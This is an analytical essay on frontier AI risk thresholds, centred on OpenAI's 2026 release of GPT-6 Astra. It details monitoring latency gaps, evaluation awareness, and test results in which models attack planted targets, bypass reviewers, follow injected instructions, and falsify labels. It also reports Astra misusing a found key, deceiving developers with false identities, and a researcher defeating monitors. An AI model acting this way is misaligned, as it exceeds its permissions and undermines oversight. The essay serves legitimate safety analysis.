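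The loss-of-control ceiling also applies to training and internal use, which release decisions do not govern. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Suppose the developer in the example has an internal model three months ahead of its public one. When the public model reaches month 7, the internal one reaches month 10, and the developer should stop training stronger models even though its released models are all well below both ceilings. If it checked the loss-of-control ceiling only at release, it could already be using a month-13 model when it approved the month-10 one.

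The second ceiling may also be lower for internal use than for release, because agents inside a company often have wider access than a customer's chatbot does.

### Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI had to deal with both ceilings at once in August 2026 because the most dangerous ability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was hacking, which counts toward the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

On August 7, OpenAI warned that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra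 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's two-week training pause had a different cause, the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. That included some of Astra's training, although Astra had not taken part in the incident. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring and to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses. It then resumed smaller-scale work but did not restart its largest run until August 28. Better jailbreak defenses would not have shortened either delay, because no customer was involved.

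On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had memorized some old flaws from its training data, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after the training data's cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

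OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the work but gave no advice. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code on the computer outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user account into one with full control within 12 hours.

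The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges and Sol solved 34, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of "Critical" refers to many hardened systems, so OpenAI's finding required some judgment about how far its own experts' results would generalize. Waiting for more certainty would have meant training and using the model under weaker controls.

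### What OpenAI did about each danger

OpenAI said it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by Astra itself, and that the second risk applies to internal development as well as to release.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and kept its most advanced hacking abilities for vetted customers. Astra completes 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack under the standard safeguards, and 92 percent for approved defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Four outside companies tried to jailbreak the system, knowing more about its defenses than a customer would, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

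OpenAI relied on alignment training, monitoring and containment to guard against unauthorized actions. It isolated research work from the internet and required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. Its internal monitoring starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the activity if they can't.

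A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour. That delay is probably short enough to interrupt a model that needs 12 hours to develop a new attack, but too long to stop one that has found a working password and needs only a minute to use it. In cases like the second, OpenAI has to depend on containment or the model's restraint.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. OpenAI still extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, where it can automatically pause or end a conversation. Because the system runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from outside software, the system can send an alert but cannot stop the task. OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it writes down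 less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the "Critical" finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the company's main protection against misaligned behavior and monitoring as an additional layer. The case for release therefore depended heavily on tests of how Astra behaves.

### The alignment tests

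Most of these tests ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, so they measure what the model itself tends to do.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction during office work | 64% | 19% |
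| Causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Receives a flag for serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The planted target imitated the circumstances of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and hid a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where a model could reach it only by breaking in. Sol broke in during more than half of its attempts at the tasks. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the tasks legitimately.

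The coding simulation is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had each model produce the next stage of the work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that restricted which code staff could put into live use. In another, it found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

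The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found more serious behavior when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise, submitting malicious code and inventing false identities to deceive their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

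Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

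### Whether a perfect score is good news

Critics of the release focused on specific behaviors whose rates had fallen from high to almost zero. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, said these drops did not encourage him, the AI newsletter Transformer reports. He thinks they suggest that OpenAI suppressed particular problems without changing the drives that caused them.

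Mowshowitz goes further in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. He would have welcomed a fall of up to about 50 to 75 percent in attacks on the planted target, but finds a fall to zero alarming. Earlier models misbehaved even when they were almost certain to be caught, which gave developers a warning. A model that behaves perfectly in those situations may have learned to recognize them. One reader objected that he would have treated any result as bad news.

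An example with invented numbers helps separate these claims. Suppose that before the test, a developer thinks its model has a 90 percent chance of being well aligned, an 8 percent chance of being misaligned and reckless, and a 2 percent chance of being misaligned and careful. Assume that a well-aligned model or a careful misaligned one would pass, and a reckless one would fail.

| | Before the test | After a perfect score |
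|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 90% | 97.8% |
| Misaligned and reckless | 8% | 0% |
| Misaligned and careful | 2% | 2.2% |

On these assumptions, the perfect score is good news overall, since the chance of misalignment falls from 10 percent to 2.2 percent. But all the remaining risk comes from a model that hides its misalignment, the kind that tests and monitors are worst at finding. To show that the score is bad news overall, Mowshowitz must also assume that training rarely fixes a problem completely, so even a much better model would usually still fail occasionally. That may be true, but one test can't establish it.

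OpenAI has some answers to the critics. It did not build training tasks to match the planted-target test, and it created the tests of the automatic reviewer and of warnings only after Astra's training ended. In the coding simulation, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of cases and Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned it, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. This check misses cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

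Astra invented false identities in the UK AI Security Institute's tests and worked around warnings in 19 percent of office tasks. A model that was carefully hiding bad aims would have had good reason to avoid both. These failures therefore make consistent deception less likely, although Astra may have behaved badly in the institute's tests because it realized they were simulations. They also show that OpenAI released a "Critical" model that still sometimes exceeds its limits.

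### Did OpenAI reach the second ceiling or raise it?

OpenAI appears to have reached the loss-of-control ceiling for some of its training, then judged that it had raised the ceiling far enough to continue. The two-week pause and the longer delay to its largest run were responses to actions its models had taken without being asked. It is harder to say which ceiling was lower for the release itself, because OpenAI worked on both pathways during the same four weeks and has not said which took longer.

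In the earlier formula for the risk from a model's own actions, R = a × b × c, Astra's hacking ability raised b, the chance that a misaligned model could succeed. OpenAI therefore had to argue that it had lowered a, the chance that the model has harmful aims, or c, the share of the harm that nobody stops in time, by enough to keep R from rising. Suppose Astra was three times as likely as Sol to succeed, and better alignment training halved the chance of harmful aims. The risk would still be 1.5 times as high, so monitoring and containment would have to cut c by a third to bring it back to Sol's level.

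OpenAI has better evidence about c than about a, because it can attack its own isolated systems and count how often the attacks succeed. In the coding simulation, most of the flagged behavior looked like excessive eagerness to finish the task, and none looked like part of a wider harmful plan, so the halving there doesn't show that a halved. A company can learn a lot about overeager models from such tests and still learn little about whether a model has harmful aims.

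OpenAI could still rely partly on Astra's limits. Astra did not reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. For severe cyber harm, however, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of causing it, whether through misuse or misalignment. It had to rely instead on well-tested safeguards against misuse and a newer, less certain argument about misalignment.

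The release decision soon covered only part of the risk. On August 28, the day it restarted its largest run, OpenAI began training a new internal model. Four days later, according to Mowshowitz, about 10,000 OpenAI agents were using that model to work on a famous mathematics problem. They finished on September 5, two days after Astra's release. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could not have known that such a new model was aligned. If OpenAI required the same alignment evaluation before internal use as it did for Astra, its staff had at most four days to do it.

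### Arguments for limits led by misuse

Developers have reasons to center their policies on misuse. They can measure uplift by comparing how people do on a task with and without a model, and they can pay attackers to test how long safeguards hold. A limit based on such measurements is harder to manipulate than one based on opinions about a model's aims. If developers had to prove that a model was aligned before doing anything with it, they might have to stop indefinitely, because nobody yet knows what would count as proof.

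As long as models are too weak to cause a catastrophe on their own, developers don't need much more than misuse safeguards. METR considers limited capability the main reason the risk was low in July. In the example above, a developer at month 6 with a second ceiling at month 10 is right to spend most of its effort on misuse, because it will reach the misuse ceiling first.

Some misuse thresholds can also warn developers about misalignment risks. A model would usually need to hack to escape, so a developer can also use a hacking threshold to decide when to strengthen its internal controls. OpenAI's hacking threshold worked this way with Astra. A biology threshold would not have, because a model could sabotage safety research without knowing anything about pathogens.

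Tighter limits also have drawbacks. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra's abilities would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Keeping the model inside the company would have denied defenders that help and left most of the risk from internal use in place.

Anthropic made a similar defense of its existing protections when OpenAI announced its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misaligned behavior that might require a pause. Those guardrails may well be better than OpenAI's were in July, but the claim is hard to accept in full because Claude models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and Anthropic has itself closed some of its riskier training environments for weeks.

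### Arguments against

One objection is that good misuse safeguards remove a ceiling that had been protecting people from both misuse and misalignment. A developer that can't safely release a model has less reason to build a stronger one. Once safeguards let it release the model, revenue and competition give it more reason to build stronger ones.

The danger is greater because developers don't know where the loss-of-control ceiling is. Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the ceiling lies somewhere between month 5 and month 20, with every point equally likely. With moderate safeguards, the developer stops at month 6 and has about a 7 percent chance of having passed the ceiling. With strong safeguards that work as intended, the developer goes on to month 15, and the chance is ten times as high, about 67 percent.

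This objection applies only to a developer that lets the misuse ceiling determine how fast it advances. A developer that assessed the danger from misalignment separately could keep its strong misuse safeguards and still stop at month 6. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether these separate assessments are good enough to make developers stop.

Stein-Perlman doubts that OpenAI draws the line in the right place. Besides the missing level of confidence, he objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company's standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, would fit any level of danger. OpenAI used nearly the same words when it concluded that Astra was ready for release. In 2025 Stein-Perlman also argued that tests of behavior can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't plotting, since a plotting model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appeared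 in testing. That argument applies to the zeros in Astra's results.

OpenAI replies, in part, that it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that the company would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor their alignment fell below a certain level. That would be a real loss-of-control limit, because it would apply before release and would not depend on customers. But OpenAI hasn't said what the level is, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise. Transformer asks why Astra had not already crossed that level.

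Anthropic's argument about misalignment is much more detailed, and Mowshowitz has a different criticism of it. He considers its list of eight dangers useful but doesn't think that dealing with all eight shows a model is safe. Anthropic chose the eight and then designed its defenses with them in mind, so its success against them is little evidence that those defenses would stop a ninth danger that nobody thought of.

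Mowshowitz also thinks the list concentrates too much on models that intend harm. In the Hugging Face incident, much of the damage was a side effect of agents trying to get a good score, and it corrupted some of OpenAI's own training. An assessment that looks for deliberate sabotage could miss such damage. He finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understands the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough by themselves. Astra is a good reason to reconsider that choice, since hacking could make several of the eight dangers possible.

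Anthropic looked for routes outside its list. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for publishing so much that counts against it, but he would rate the overall risk as medium rather than low. The two ratings have no agreed numerical meaning, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

### Release dates and periodic assessments

Even a careful assessment can come too late if it happens only at release, because an AI model can do damage before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares developers' tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger is to the customer, who can't be hurt by a product still in the factory.

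This is why METR prefers regular studies of whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to combine such studies into a picture of the industry, and METR's study of four companies in early 2026 was the first attempt. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access it received let it set a limit on the risk without caveats that its earlier work had needed.

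Such studies can examine things that a test of one model can't. For example, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model and trying to defeat the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have detected the attempts almost immediately. A developer could learn from this that its protection depends on the monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, whichever model it releases next.

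The method also has weaknesses. Companies could leave the study at any time without anyone announcing it, so one that did badly could have withdrawn. They could also remove private information from the report, though they could not veto its publication. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions.

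METR's studies are also infrequent. One ended in mid-March, and METR tentatively planned the next for late 2026. The Hugging Face incident and Astra's release came in between. Studies eight or nine months apart can find lasting weaknesses in a company's monitoring, but METR can't use them to approve a model that staff start using four days after training begins.

A better line for loss of control would therefore combine regular outside studies with a check before each new model gets broad access inside the company. OpenAI's alignment evaluation for Astra and Google DeepMind's internal safety case reviews are such checks, but each company decides for itself whether its model has passed.
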